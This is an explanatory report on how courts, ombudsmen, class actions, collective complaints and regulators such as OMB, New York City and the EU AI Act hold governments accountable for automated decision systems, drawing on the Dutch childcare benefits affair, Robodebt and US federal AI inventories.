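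Judges also tend to ask whether an agency followed the right procedure, so an agency could comply with nearly all of these rulings and still use an algorithm that makes decisions worse. The equality duty in *Bridges* required the police to investigate bias but set no limit on how much bias was acceptable. The SyRI court did not require evidence that the system caught more fraud than ordinary checks. Judges have good reasons to be careful about demanding more, since elected governments are entitled to choose their policies and courts may lack the expertise to design a better model.

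Finally, a government that loses in court can pass a new law or build a new system, which isn't necessarily evasion. Hesse's lawmakers had to write limits that the old law lacked, and the court had invited them to do so. But somebody has to check whether the new version complies, and that usually means another lawsuit. The Society for Civil Rights, which organised the first German case, has since challenged Hesse's amended law. In France, La Quadrature du Net began a second challenge in November 2026, against the agreements that let the police and benefits offices exchange information. It had found that benefits offices had investigated people at the request of the police (La Quadrature du Net, 2026).

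## What can ombudsmen and collective complaints achieve?

Suing a government usually requires lawyers and takes years, but anyone can complain to an ombudsman for free. In 2017, ombudsmen in the Netherlands and Australia each published a critical report on an agency that was wrongly demanding money from people who had received benefits. After the reports, the affected Dutch parents waited more than two years for compensation, and the Australian agency kept issuing unlawful debts for another two and a half years.

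### From complaints to an inquiry

An ombudsman usually hears about one person's problem at a time and has to notice when many problems share a cause. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about Australia's federal agencies, recorded 241 complaints about automated benefit debts between November 2016 and January 2017. In February 2016, a Dutch lawyer complained to the Netherlands' National Ombudsman that the tax service was taking far too long over objections from three of her clients. She also pointed out a wider pattern, that the service had stopped childcare benefit for all 232 parents who used the same childminding agency.

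Both ombudsmen can open an inquiry on their own initiative, which lets them examine how an agency treated people who never complained. They can question officials and obtain files that a claimant would never see. In Australia, the ombudsman can ask for documents informally or demand them in a formal notice, but refusing carries a penalty only if there was a formal notice. After an inquiry, the ombudsman publishes findings and recommendations, and may later check whether the agency followed them. Neither ombudsman can cancel a debt or order an agency to pay compensation.

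### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Working parents in the Netherlands can get a childcare benefit, which the tax service pays in advance. In 2013 the service suspected fraud at one childminding agency and visited 20 of its childminders. It found missing and inconsistent timesheets but had not established that any particular parent had claimed wrongly. On 9 July 2014 it nevertheless entered an end date in its computer system for the benefits of all the agency's 232 parents, in most cases 1 September.

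Under the law, the service should first ask a parent for evidence, then send a reminder if necessary, then suspend the payments if it had a concrete reason for suspicion, and end the benefit only if the parent turned out not to qualify. The ombudsman's report *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017) found that the service had instead started by ending the benefit. The service explained that it had wanted to stop parents from fabricating evidence. When parents submitted their papers, it told nearly all of them that the evidence was insufficient, but not what was missing.

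The decision then became harder to reverse, because parents could claim the benefit only if they had paid their childcare bills in full, and most could not pay without the benefit. The service treated the unpaid autumn bills as a reason to reclaim what it had paid from January to August as well. If parents tried to reapply from 1 September, the computer system rejected the date. According to the service, the system would have accepted 2 September, but the service deliberately didn't tell anyone.

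The parents filed 390 objections. The service missed the legal deadline in 160 of these cases, by an average of 18 months. By November 2016 it had decided 344 of the objections and upheld 51% of them.

The ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, concluded in August 2017 that the service had been disproportionately harsh. He recommended that it follow the legal steps, tell people exactly which evidence was missing, apologise and offer compensation, and re-examine rejected objections within three months. The service had already stopped ending benefits before asking questions, after the country's highest administrative court criticised the practice in March. It also agreed to re-examine rejected objections, but would not reopen the files of parents who had never objected or whose cases had ended.

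The apology took much longer. In September 2017 civil servants wrote a memo for the responsible minister on the legal consequences of apologising (Ministerie van Financiën, *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang*, 2017). The ombudsman was still asking about apologies in April 2018, as the reply he received in May shows (Ministerie van Financiën, *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, 2018). He later repeated his request for a solution after another court ruling, according to Nextens. An MP told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that five years had passed and MPs had sent the government six sets of written questions by the time the tax service apologised. The government began compensating this group at the end of 2019, after an advisory committee told it to.

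The scandal extended far beyond one childminding agency. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, the government resigned the next month, and the state has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims. The tax service had also used a self-learning risk model to select benefit applications for checks, and the data protection authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. The ombudsman did not examine that model in his report. In the case he investigated, a specialist fraud team had singled out the childminding agency, so these parents would have lost their benefits even without an algorithm.

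### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people reported while on benefits with their income in tax records. Benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax records usually gave only a yearly total. If a person didn't supply the missing details, the software averaged the total over the time her employer said she had worked, much as Michigan's did with quarterly wages.

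Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing, but her old employer's tax return lists her as employed all year. The software divides her A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and assumes that she earned A$1,000 in each. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100:

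| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| What she really earned | A$2,000 | Nothing |
| What the software assumes she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due if the software were right | None claimed | A$50 |

She owes nothing, but she now appears to owe A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, and the department could add a 10% fee. Averaging works for someone with steady wages, but many people on benefits have casual jobs or work for only part of the year.

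The department had used averaging before, but only as a last resort. Each year it found about 300,000 mismatches between the two sets of records, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most suspicious. They could use legal powers to get payslips from employers. Under Robodebt the department stopped doing this and left people to find the payslips themselves, sometimes from six years earlier. Each case then cost so little that the department planned 783,000 of them for 2016–17.

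### The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report

The acting ombudsman, Richard Glenn, published *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* in April 2017. Its cases include five people whose debts the department had recalculated (Glenn, 2017). Their combined debt fell from about A$16,200 to A$1,200, and two of them owed nothing. These people had complained, so their cases don't show how often the debts were wrong. The department didn't know either, because it had never estimated how many debts were too high. Glenn suggested that it test a sizeable sample.

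The inquiry improved the scheme. During the inquiry, the department added a helpline number to its letters, began accepting bank statements as evidence and stopped automatically charging the 10% fee to people who responded. In eight recommendations, Glenn asked for clearer explanations of averaging, more help with finding evidence and an evaluation before the scheme grew further.

Glenn did not recommend ending averaging, though. He was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department at the time. By that standard, the invented woman's A$5,850 debt is accurate, because the department has only her yearly total. An appendix to Glenn's report explained that the law counted income fortnight by fortnight and that tax records lacked this detail, but the report did not comment on whether averaging was lawful.

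### What the ombudsman did not see

In 2022 a new government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence. It found that the Department of Social Services had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the Royal Commission's account of how officials responded to questions from Glenn's staff. Officials at first did not mention the advice. They later handed it over with a favourable opinion from 2017, which a lawyer had written under pressure, and falsely said that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. They withheld the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that this was untrue.

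The anti-corruption commission concluded in March 2026 that one senior official had intentionally misled the ombudsman. It did not refer her to prosecutors, because key admissions she made during the investigation are not admissible in a criminal court.

Glenn had doubts despite the deception. His staff were not convinced by the 2017 opinion, and he removed a passage from a draft of his report about doubts over whether the scheme was legal. He told the Royal Commission that he chose not to comment because he hadn't been able to reach a clear view, according to The Canberra Times. He also accepted that he should have referred the department to a tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023).

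An ombudsman isn't a judge, so Glenn had some reason to be cautious about declaring a government programme unlawful, but he could have published his doubts without claiming to settle the question. The Royal Commission thought he should have left the passage in and considered getting outside legal advice or formally recommending that the department get some. It concluded that his inquiry "did more harm than good" because the scheme's defenders could use it to deflect criticism.

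The department paused the scheme in January 2017 and resumed it after the report. Officials later assured a new minister that the ombudsman had endorsed the scheme's ability to calculate debts accurately, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

Two years later, Glenn's permanent successor, Michael Manthorpe, checked whether the department had carried out the recommendations. His draft included a section on legality. The head of the department wrote to him on 8 March 2019 that the legal position was "not uncertain", and Manthorpe took the section out. On 27 March she received draft advice from government lawyers that a woman challenging averaging in court had good prospects of winning. She didn't tell Manthorpe. He published his report a week later, writing that the departments had made "significant progress" (Commonwealth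 Ombudsman, 2019).

That court case did more to end Robodebt than either inquiry. Two women had sued over their debts. The department recalculated the first woman's debt five days after she filed, and the Royal Commission found that it was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging. But to defend itself, the department had to ask its lawyers whether averaging was legal. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of it were not legal. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

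### Could an ombudsman have stopped either scheme?

The Dutch ombudsman plainly condemned the tax service, which agreed with much of what he wrote. But his recommendations were not binding, so the service could still delay apologies and compensation. His inquiry also covered only one childminding agency. In 2016 he had criticised the service for making 3,745 families wait three to six months for a different benefit, and he called the resemblance between the two cases worrying. An inquiry into every group of parents the service had treated as suspects might have revealed the scale of the scandal, but it would have taken longer to help the 232 parents in his inquiry.

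The Australian ombudsman had a better chance of stopping a whole scheme, because the same legal question, whether averaging was lawful, applied to every case. When the government finally got a clear answer from the Solicitor-General, it gave up averaging within two months. If Glenn had got the same answer in April 2017, the department would have found it much harder to restart the scheme, which was already paused.

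He didn't get one partly because his office asked for documents instead of demanding them. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues* quotes the Royal Commission's view that the ombudsman had assumed public servants would cooperate in good faith. A law the Australian parliament passed in February 2025 is meant to make the ombudsman less dependent on that good faith. Officials now have a legal duty to help the ombudsman, whose staff can search an agency's electronic records themselves, remotely if necessary. An agency that refuses reasonable assistance commits an offence.

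The campaign group Civil Liberties Australia fairly objected that the ombudsman still can't rule on a complaint, and that the law doesn't guarantee a tough ombudsman. Direct access might have revealed the instructions behind the 2014 advice, but Glenn already had doubts and left those doubts out of his report.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman has since been more direct in its criticism. In August 2025 it reported that software had cancelled the benefits of 964 jobseekers between 2022 and 2024, even though a change in the law required an official to first consider whether cancellation was justified. A 2026 Greens party statement, *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues*, cites an ombudsman's finding that two departments had failed to comply with social security law for six years.

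### Looking for systems before people complain

Unlike Glenn, the ombudsman for the state of New South Wales asked outside barristers whether an agency's automated system was legal. Revenue NSW, which collects fines and other debts for the state, had used software to order banks to hand over money from debtors' accounts, leaving some vulnerable people with empty accounts. iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system* reports the conclusion that the agency acted unlawfully from 2016 until it changed the system in 2019. By the barristers' reasoning, which applies well beyond debt collection, an agency can't simply let software make a decision that a law gives to an official.

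The ombudsman published this case in 2021 as part of a wider analysis of how administrative law applies to automated decisions. He then paid a university research centre, ADM+S, to find out which systems public bodies in the state were using. In March 2024, he presented the state parliament with the resulting list of 275 systems in use or in preparation, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector*.

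The list is incomplete. Cyber Daily's *NSW public sector using or developing over 275 ADM and AI tools* (2024) reports that only about a quarter of the 439 public bodies took part and that the search found another 702 possible tools. Of the bodies that replied, 46 of 77 state agencies and 14 of 35 local councils had or planned such systems (IDM's *NSW State and Local Governments on Automation Overdrive*). ADM+S's *Research Report* describes the work as a mapping, not a count.

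Even an incomplete list lets an ombudsman choose a system to investigate before anyone has complained about it. But agencies that know their system is legally doubtful may be the least likely to list it voluntarily. Australia's new search powers could help find such systems at the federal level, and checking random samples of decisions could also help.

### Complaining on behalf of a group

People in the EU can also complain together, or let an organisation do it for them. Article 80 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person ask a data protection non-profit to complain to the regulator or go to court on their behalf. The non-profit can also claim compensation for that person if national law permits. EU countries may let such groups act without anyone's request, but then the groups cannot claim compensation under the GDPR.

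Acting without a request is useful when an agency keeps its algorithm secret, as the Dutch government did with SyRI. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice made this easier for consumer associations. In a German case against Meta, the owner of Facebook, it ruled that an association could sue without identifying a particular person whose data the company had misused.

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, even if the AI system has never affected them. A council employee could report her employer, or a charity could report a system used in another city. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work, whereas under the GDPR a complainant can go to court if the regulator doesn't deal with the complaint.

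Under the Act's original timetable, Article 85 has applied since August 2026. People can use it to report a banned practice such as social scoring, but they can't yet use it against a benefits office for poor human oversight, because the oversight duty doesn't apply until December 2027.

The Representative Actions Directive, which EU countries have had to apply since June 2023, lets approved organisations ask a court to order a company to stop breaking certain EU laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act, and to compensate the consumers it has harmed. The directive covers only "traders", so it could help customers whose bank has used a credit-scoring model unlawfully, but probably not people whom a benefits office has wrongly accused of fraud. Some national laws are broader. The organisations that defeated SyRI relied on Dutch rules that also allow cases against the state.

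| Route | Who can start it | Does it cover a benefits office? | Can it win money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, with a person's request | A non-profit group | Yes | If national law allows |
| GDPR, without a request | A non-profit group, if national law allows | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | Yes, once the relevant duties apply | No |
| Representative Actions Directive | An approved organisation | Probably not | Yes |
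| Class action in Australia or Michigan | Someone the agency has harmed | Yes | Yes |

### What two class actions paid

In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. Australia's federal rules include all of those people unless they opt out, so somebody who never complained can still receive money. In the Robodebt case, the Commonwealth Ombudsman received 331 complaints about the scheme's debts in the five months to March 2017, while the class action covered hundreds of thousands of people.

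The lead claimant, Katherine Prygodicz, filed the case on 19 November 2019, the day the government announced the end of averaging. By then the government had wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The parties settled a year later. Newspapers have valued the deal at A$1.2 billion or A$1.8 billion, but most of either figure is refunds and cancelled debts. The settlement added A$112 million in new money, roughly the interest on what the government had taken.

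In Michigan, Grant Bauserman sued in September 2015 on behalf of himself and others whom the unemployment agency's software had accused of fraud. The state had seized his tax refunds. The case went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice before anyone could be paid. State law gave people only six months to act, and in 2019 the court ruled that this period began when the state took someone's money, not when it sent the accusation. Bauserman had therefore sued in time, but another man who had joined the suit had not. In 2022 the court ruled four to three that people could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state settled three months later.

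| | Robodebt | *Bauserman* |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | November 2019 | September 2015 |
| Settled | November 2020 | October 2022 |
| Court approved the settlement | June 2021 | Early 2024 |
| New money | A$112 million | US$20 million |
| People who shared it | About 394,000 | About 3,000 |
| Average, before legal costs | About A$280 | About US$6,700 |

The Michigan group received much more per person, but the group was small. The agency reversed more than 40,000 fraud findings when it re-examined its files, so most of the people it had wrongly accused probably got nothing from this settlement. Many had no seized money to sue over because they had never paid the state anything, although a false accusation of fraud can do harm in other ways.

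The Robodebt claimants' lawyers went back to court with evidence from the Royal Commission that officials had known about the scheme's legal problems. In September 2025 the government agreed, subject to the court's approval, to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the original compensation. Claimants who settle before the facts come out may therefore accept too little, but waiting for a public inquiry would have left the Robodebt claimants without any compensation until at least 2023.

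### Who misses out?

People can't complain about an algorithm if they don't know it was used. Residents of New South Wales have few ways to find out when public servants use automated systems to make decisions about them, according to ADM+S's *Executive Report*. The state's ombudsman, Paul Miller, believes that anyone materially affected by such a decision has a right to know what part automation played in it (iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector*). If decision letters included this information, more people could realise that they shared a problem. This would help less if people didn't open the letters. In a 2015 pilot of Robodebt, only 40% of people contacted the department after its first letter.

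Some people know that something is wrong but think it is their own fault. In Glenn's report, a security guard with irregular shifts confirmed his yearly income online because the figure was correct. He didn't realise that the software would average it, and he received a debt of A$3,777 that was later reduced to zero. A lawyer or advice charity that sees many such cases is much more likely than any one client to suspect the software.

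That kind of help costs money, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government take account of legal aid services' public-interest work when it next reviewed their funding. Private lawyers may take a large class action without charging in advance because they expect to recover their fees if they win, but smaller cases are less attractive. If software wrongly refuses 300 people €400 each, their claims total €120,000, and proving what went wrong could easily cost more. An ombudsman is probably the best hope for a group like this, because the inquiry doesn't have to pay for itself.

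Neither route is much help to someone who needs money this month. One woman in Glenn's report received a debt notice days before giving birth and could not deal with it for five weeks, while her newborn was ill in hospital. By then the department had passed the debt to a debt collector. It later promised Glenn that it would pause collection whenever someone asked for an internal review. A government agency could also pause collection for everyone in a similar position as soon as an ombudsman opens an inquiry, then collect any debts that prove to be real.

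The Dutch parents needed the tax service to keep paying their childcare benefit until it had looked at their papers. A pause in collection would not have been enough, because they had childcare bills of hundreds of euros a month, and some gave up work when the benefit stopped.

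## Who enforces these safeguards, and what happens when agencies ignore them?

An ombudsman can recommend that an agency stop using an unlawful system, but usually can't force it to. Impact assessments and approval rules have a similar weakness if nobody acts when an agency skips them. Governments can enforce their rules in several ways, but most work less well against a public agency than against a company.

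| Tool | How well it works against a government's own agency |
|---|---|
| Forbidding use | Well, if someone outside the agency checks that it has stopped |
| Withholding money | Best between levels of government, as when Washington charges states for errors in food assistance |
| Fines | Weakly, because public money pays them |
| Public reporting | Only if the reports are accurate and somebody reads them |
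| Audits | Good at finding problems, but most auditors can only recommend changes |
| Private lawsuits | Well but slowly, and only if the law lets someone sue |

The Dutch data protection authority fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawfully using nationality data in childcare benefits, and €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Taxpayers funded both fines, and the money went back to the state. Fining a company reduces its owners' profit, which may lead them to replace the managers, but a tax service has no such owners.

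### The American duty to stop

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, is a memorandum from the White House budget office, which also sets management rules for federal agencies. It gave them until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to each high-impact use, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. An agency must:

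- test the system before use;
- complete an impact assessment, including a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system;
- monitor its performance and any harm;
- train the staff who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer the people affected a human review and an appeal, when appropriate;
- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

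Agencies had to safely stop any high-impact use that did not meet these requirements by the deadline. They already had some time to prepare, because a similar Biden-era memorandum had set a deadline of 1 December 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

This resembles Green's burden of proof, since an agency without the evidence has to give up the system. But the agency judges its own evidence, and it can test the software without testing whether its staff catch errors. It also has three ways to keep a system without meeting the requirements:

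| Way out | Who decides | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the use as not high-impact | An agency official | The output is not a principal basis for a significant decision |
| Waive a requirement | The agency's Chief AI Officer | Meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations |
| Call the use a pilot | The Chief AI Officer | The scale and duration are limited |

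OMB presumes that 15 categories of AI use are high-impact, including decisions about benefits, fraud detection and federal hiring. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must tell the Chief AI Officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary. OMB can ask to see the reasoning, but the agency makes the final decision. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone refused a loan can't sue an agency for violating it. Like the EU's AI Act, it excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as Michigan's wage-averaging program.

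### What agencies did by the deadline

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies. Their responses varied widely:

| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended every use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Reported on safeguards for 90 uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
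| State | Retired one use; gave no information about appeals for two others |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system; had not finished the safeguards for its one deployed high-impact use |
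| Commerce, Health, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no update and did not comment |

Some of these reclassifications may have been correct. A tool that helps staff draft emails, for example, is not usually a principal basis for deciding anyone's rights. But the requirements stop applying once a system is reclassified, even if the new classification is wrong.

Agencies hardly used waivers. The reporters found one, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document-search tool that the Energy Department did not consider high-impact. Shortly before the deadline, Langevin (2026) had warned in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the waiver rules gave agencies a lot of discretion. Deciding that a use was not high-impact turned out to be an easier way to avoid the requirements, because it lifts all of them, while a waiver lifts only those it names and a Chief AI Officer has to recertify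 it every year.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), DHS has now described the safeguards for most of its more than 50 high-impact uses. But it also downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier description of the tool's safeguards.

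Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of DHS, moved a licence-plate tool back to pilot status, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. The agency deleted the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had been marked "in-progress". Pilots are supposed to apply the safeguards where practicable, so the change of status did not justify deleting the entries.

The same agency retired Hurricane Score, a model it had used since 2019 to rate how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond. This may be the memorandum's most important success, but the department did not explain why it retired the model. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it hadn't helped.

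### Three years of inventories

Federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires them to answer questions about testing, training, appeals and other safeguards only for fully deployed high-impact uses. An agency that reclassifies a system as no longer high-impact therefore has fewer duties and publishes less about the system.

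Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, compared the inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which grew from 710 entries to 3,611. The inventories have no permanent identification numbers, so the researchers matched entries by title, description and office, and checked uncertain matches by hand. They found 272 uses that agencies had put in the top risk categories in 2024 and that also appeared in 2025:

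| Classification in 2025 | Number of uses |
|---|---|
| High-impact | 228 |
| Presumed high-impact, but determined not to be | 16 |
| Not high-impact | 28 |

Of the 272, 44 (16%) left the top category. Agencies had to give a written reason for 16 of the 44 but not for the other 28, and they gave none for 18 of those 28. The written reasons were often uninformative. The Justice Department gave the same sentence, which mostly repeated OMB's definition, for all 32 of its uses in the "presumed" category.

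These figures don't show how many of the 44 changes were wrong, and they leave out any systems that couldn't be matched because an agency had renamed them. But some classifications are hard to reconcile. For example, two Justice Department offices listed PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, but only one called it high-impact.

Agencies reported established operator training for only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses. The figure is low partly because Das and colleagues used OMB's combined file as it stood in April 2026, in which VA had left the question blank for every use. Without VA's roughly 94 uses, the figure is about 31%. VA later filled in its safeguard entries, and DHS updated its own in July, so 18.1% is no longer a reliable estimate of how many operators have had training. It does show how little agencies had reported to OMB around the deadline.

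A new inventory can also omit what an agency previously reported about the same system. In 2024, DHS reported that people could contest a Hurricane Score result through an established process. In 2025, it reported that the law precluded an appeal, without noting or explaining the change.

### When human review becomes an exemption

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the data and logic behind the AI's work before adopting it has her own basis for the decision, so the AI is not a principal basis.

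OPM has a reason to want faster hiring. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, it puts the average time to hire at 87 days and complains that agencies have been too cautious about the high-impact standard. OPM is careful not to say that human oversight alone exempts a system, a claim that would contradict M-25-21.

But its argument depends on the review being independent in practice, and agencies can skip the pre-deployment testing that might show whether it is. The assumption of independence, which Green criticises, is now used as a reason not to do that testing. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, objected that AI could assess candidates and make recommendations about them without any of the minimum safeguards.

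An agency could instead measure the AI's influence by hiding its recommendation for a random half of applicants, much as Dane County did with its bail score. Suppose officials interview 60% of the applicants the AI favours when they can see its recommendation, but only 35% when they can't. The AI would then be changing one in four decisions about that group, and the agency could hardly call the AI's influence minor.

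The same disagreement has arisen over fraud detection. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA), an internal watchdog, reported on a pilot to find fraud in pandemic loans. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but the SBA's managers did not, even though the model could flag a loan as fraudulent. The agency had also left the pilot out of its inventory.

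The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better way of identifying high-impact uses, but this doesn't determine how it will classify the use in dispute. The inspector general could make the disagreement public but could not overrule the agency's managers.

Audits have found similar problems for years. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories. DHS agreed to correct its inventory, but in 2024 auditors still found gaps in a newer version. The SBA did not publish an inventory until March 2026, although work on the requirement began in 2020. GAO (2026) reports that SBA officials could not work out why.

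### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies mainly to private employers, but it has the same weakness. An employer may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias in the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool, but may keep using it even if the audit finds a large gap between groups.

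The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that counts a score as one of several equal factors is exempt, and employers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies.

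In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool was exempt, or might have ignored the rule. Posting an audit can also be risky, since a bad result could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination.

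The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. In two years, the responsible department had received only two complaints about these tools. The audit found that the city's 311 helpline misdirected three-quarters of test calls about them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

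Relying on complaints works badly here because a candidate who never received a notice may not know that software rejected her. It also weakens employers' financial reason to comply. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. If an audit costs $20,000 and an employer would owe $50,000 if caught without one, an employer that cares only about money will skip the audit unless it thinks the chance of being caught is above 40%. With so few complaints and such weak inspections, the real chance was probably far lower.

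New York's employers and the federal agencies can escape the rules by describing the algorithm as less important than the person using it. Outsiders can't tell from the public record alone whether that description is true. Canada's low number of published assessments is hard to interpret for a similar reason.

### Who can act under the EU's AI Act?

The EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, high-risk systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply if they are already on the market when the duties start and their design does not change significantly.

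Once the duties apply, a company could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for most violations. For banned practices, the limits are €35 million and 7%. But Article 99 lets each country decide to what extent it can fine its own public bodies. Data protection law offers a similar choice. Germany exempts its public authorities from fines under that law, while the Dutch data protection regulator could fine the Tax Administration. Welfare offices in different countries could therefore face very different penalties for breaking the same rule.

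Article 99 also doesn't include skipping the fundamental rights impact assessment among the breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million, so national law has to set any penalty for it.

Several authorities can act without imposing a fine:

- The national market surveillance authority can investigate a system, demand changes and take it off the market.
- For police, migration and court systems, a data protection authority or a similarly independent body normally does this job.
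- National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about a system and ask for a technical test if the documents aren't enough.
- The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions and can fine them up to €1.5 million.

The Act also lets providers decide that a system on its high-risk list is not high-risk, but they must document their reasons before launch. If the market surveillance authority, an outside regulator, disagrees, it can order the provider to comply, and it can fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The SBA's inspector general had no such power. However, the authority has to notice the system first, and the provider can launch it in the meantime.

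### Making the rules harder to avoid

**Classification by an outsider** deals with the problem most directly. The outsider need not review every system and could check only a subset, such as the 110 uses in the 2025 federal inventory that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. At one working day each, one reviewer could check them in about five months. The reviewer would need access to the system and the power to reject the agency's answer, and should not work for an office that promotes the same technology, as OPM does in hiring.

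Requiring **reasons for every reclassification** would take fewer resources. Das and colleagues recommend that an agency state the old and new categories, the office responsible, the evidence it considered, and whether the system itself changed or only the criteria or the record. This would have helped readers understand the 18 unexplained changes. But the Justice Department's repeated use of one sentence suggests that agencies will give standard wording as their reasons unless somebody can send it back. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* supplies sample wording for agencies that want a waiver.

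**Automatic expiry** would end an agency's permission to use a system on a fixed date unless someone outside the agency renewed it. M-25-21 instead relies on each agency to shut down its own system. Expiry would give agencies a reason to avoid delay, but switching off a useful tool because of late paperwork could hurt the public, including patients at VA, which uses AI to help review colonoscopies and breast exams. A regulator could grant a short extension in such cases and publish the reason. Expiry also works only if lawmakers keep to the date. San Diego's council gave its departments three more years when they missed their deadline, and the EU moved its own deadline.

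**A right to sue** would let a court decide whether an algorithm was a principal basis for a decision. Oakland's surveillance ordinance lets people sue over violations, while M-25-21 does not. To limit the cost to taxpayers, the right could exclude damages and only allow a claimant or an organisation to seek an order requiring the agency to complete and publish a missing assessment. But the right would be of little use against a system like the SBA's fraud pilot, which was missing from the public inventory.
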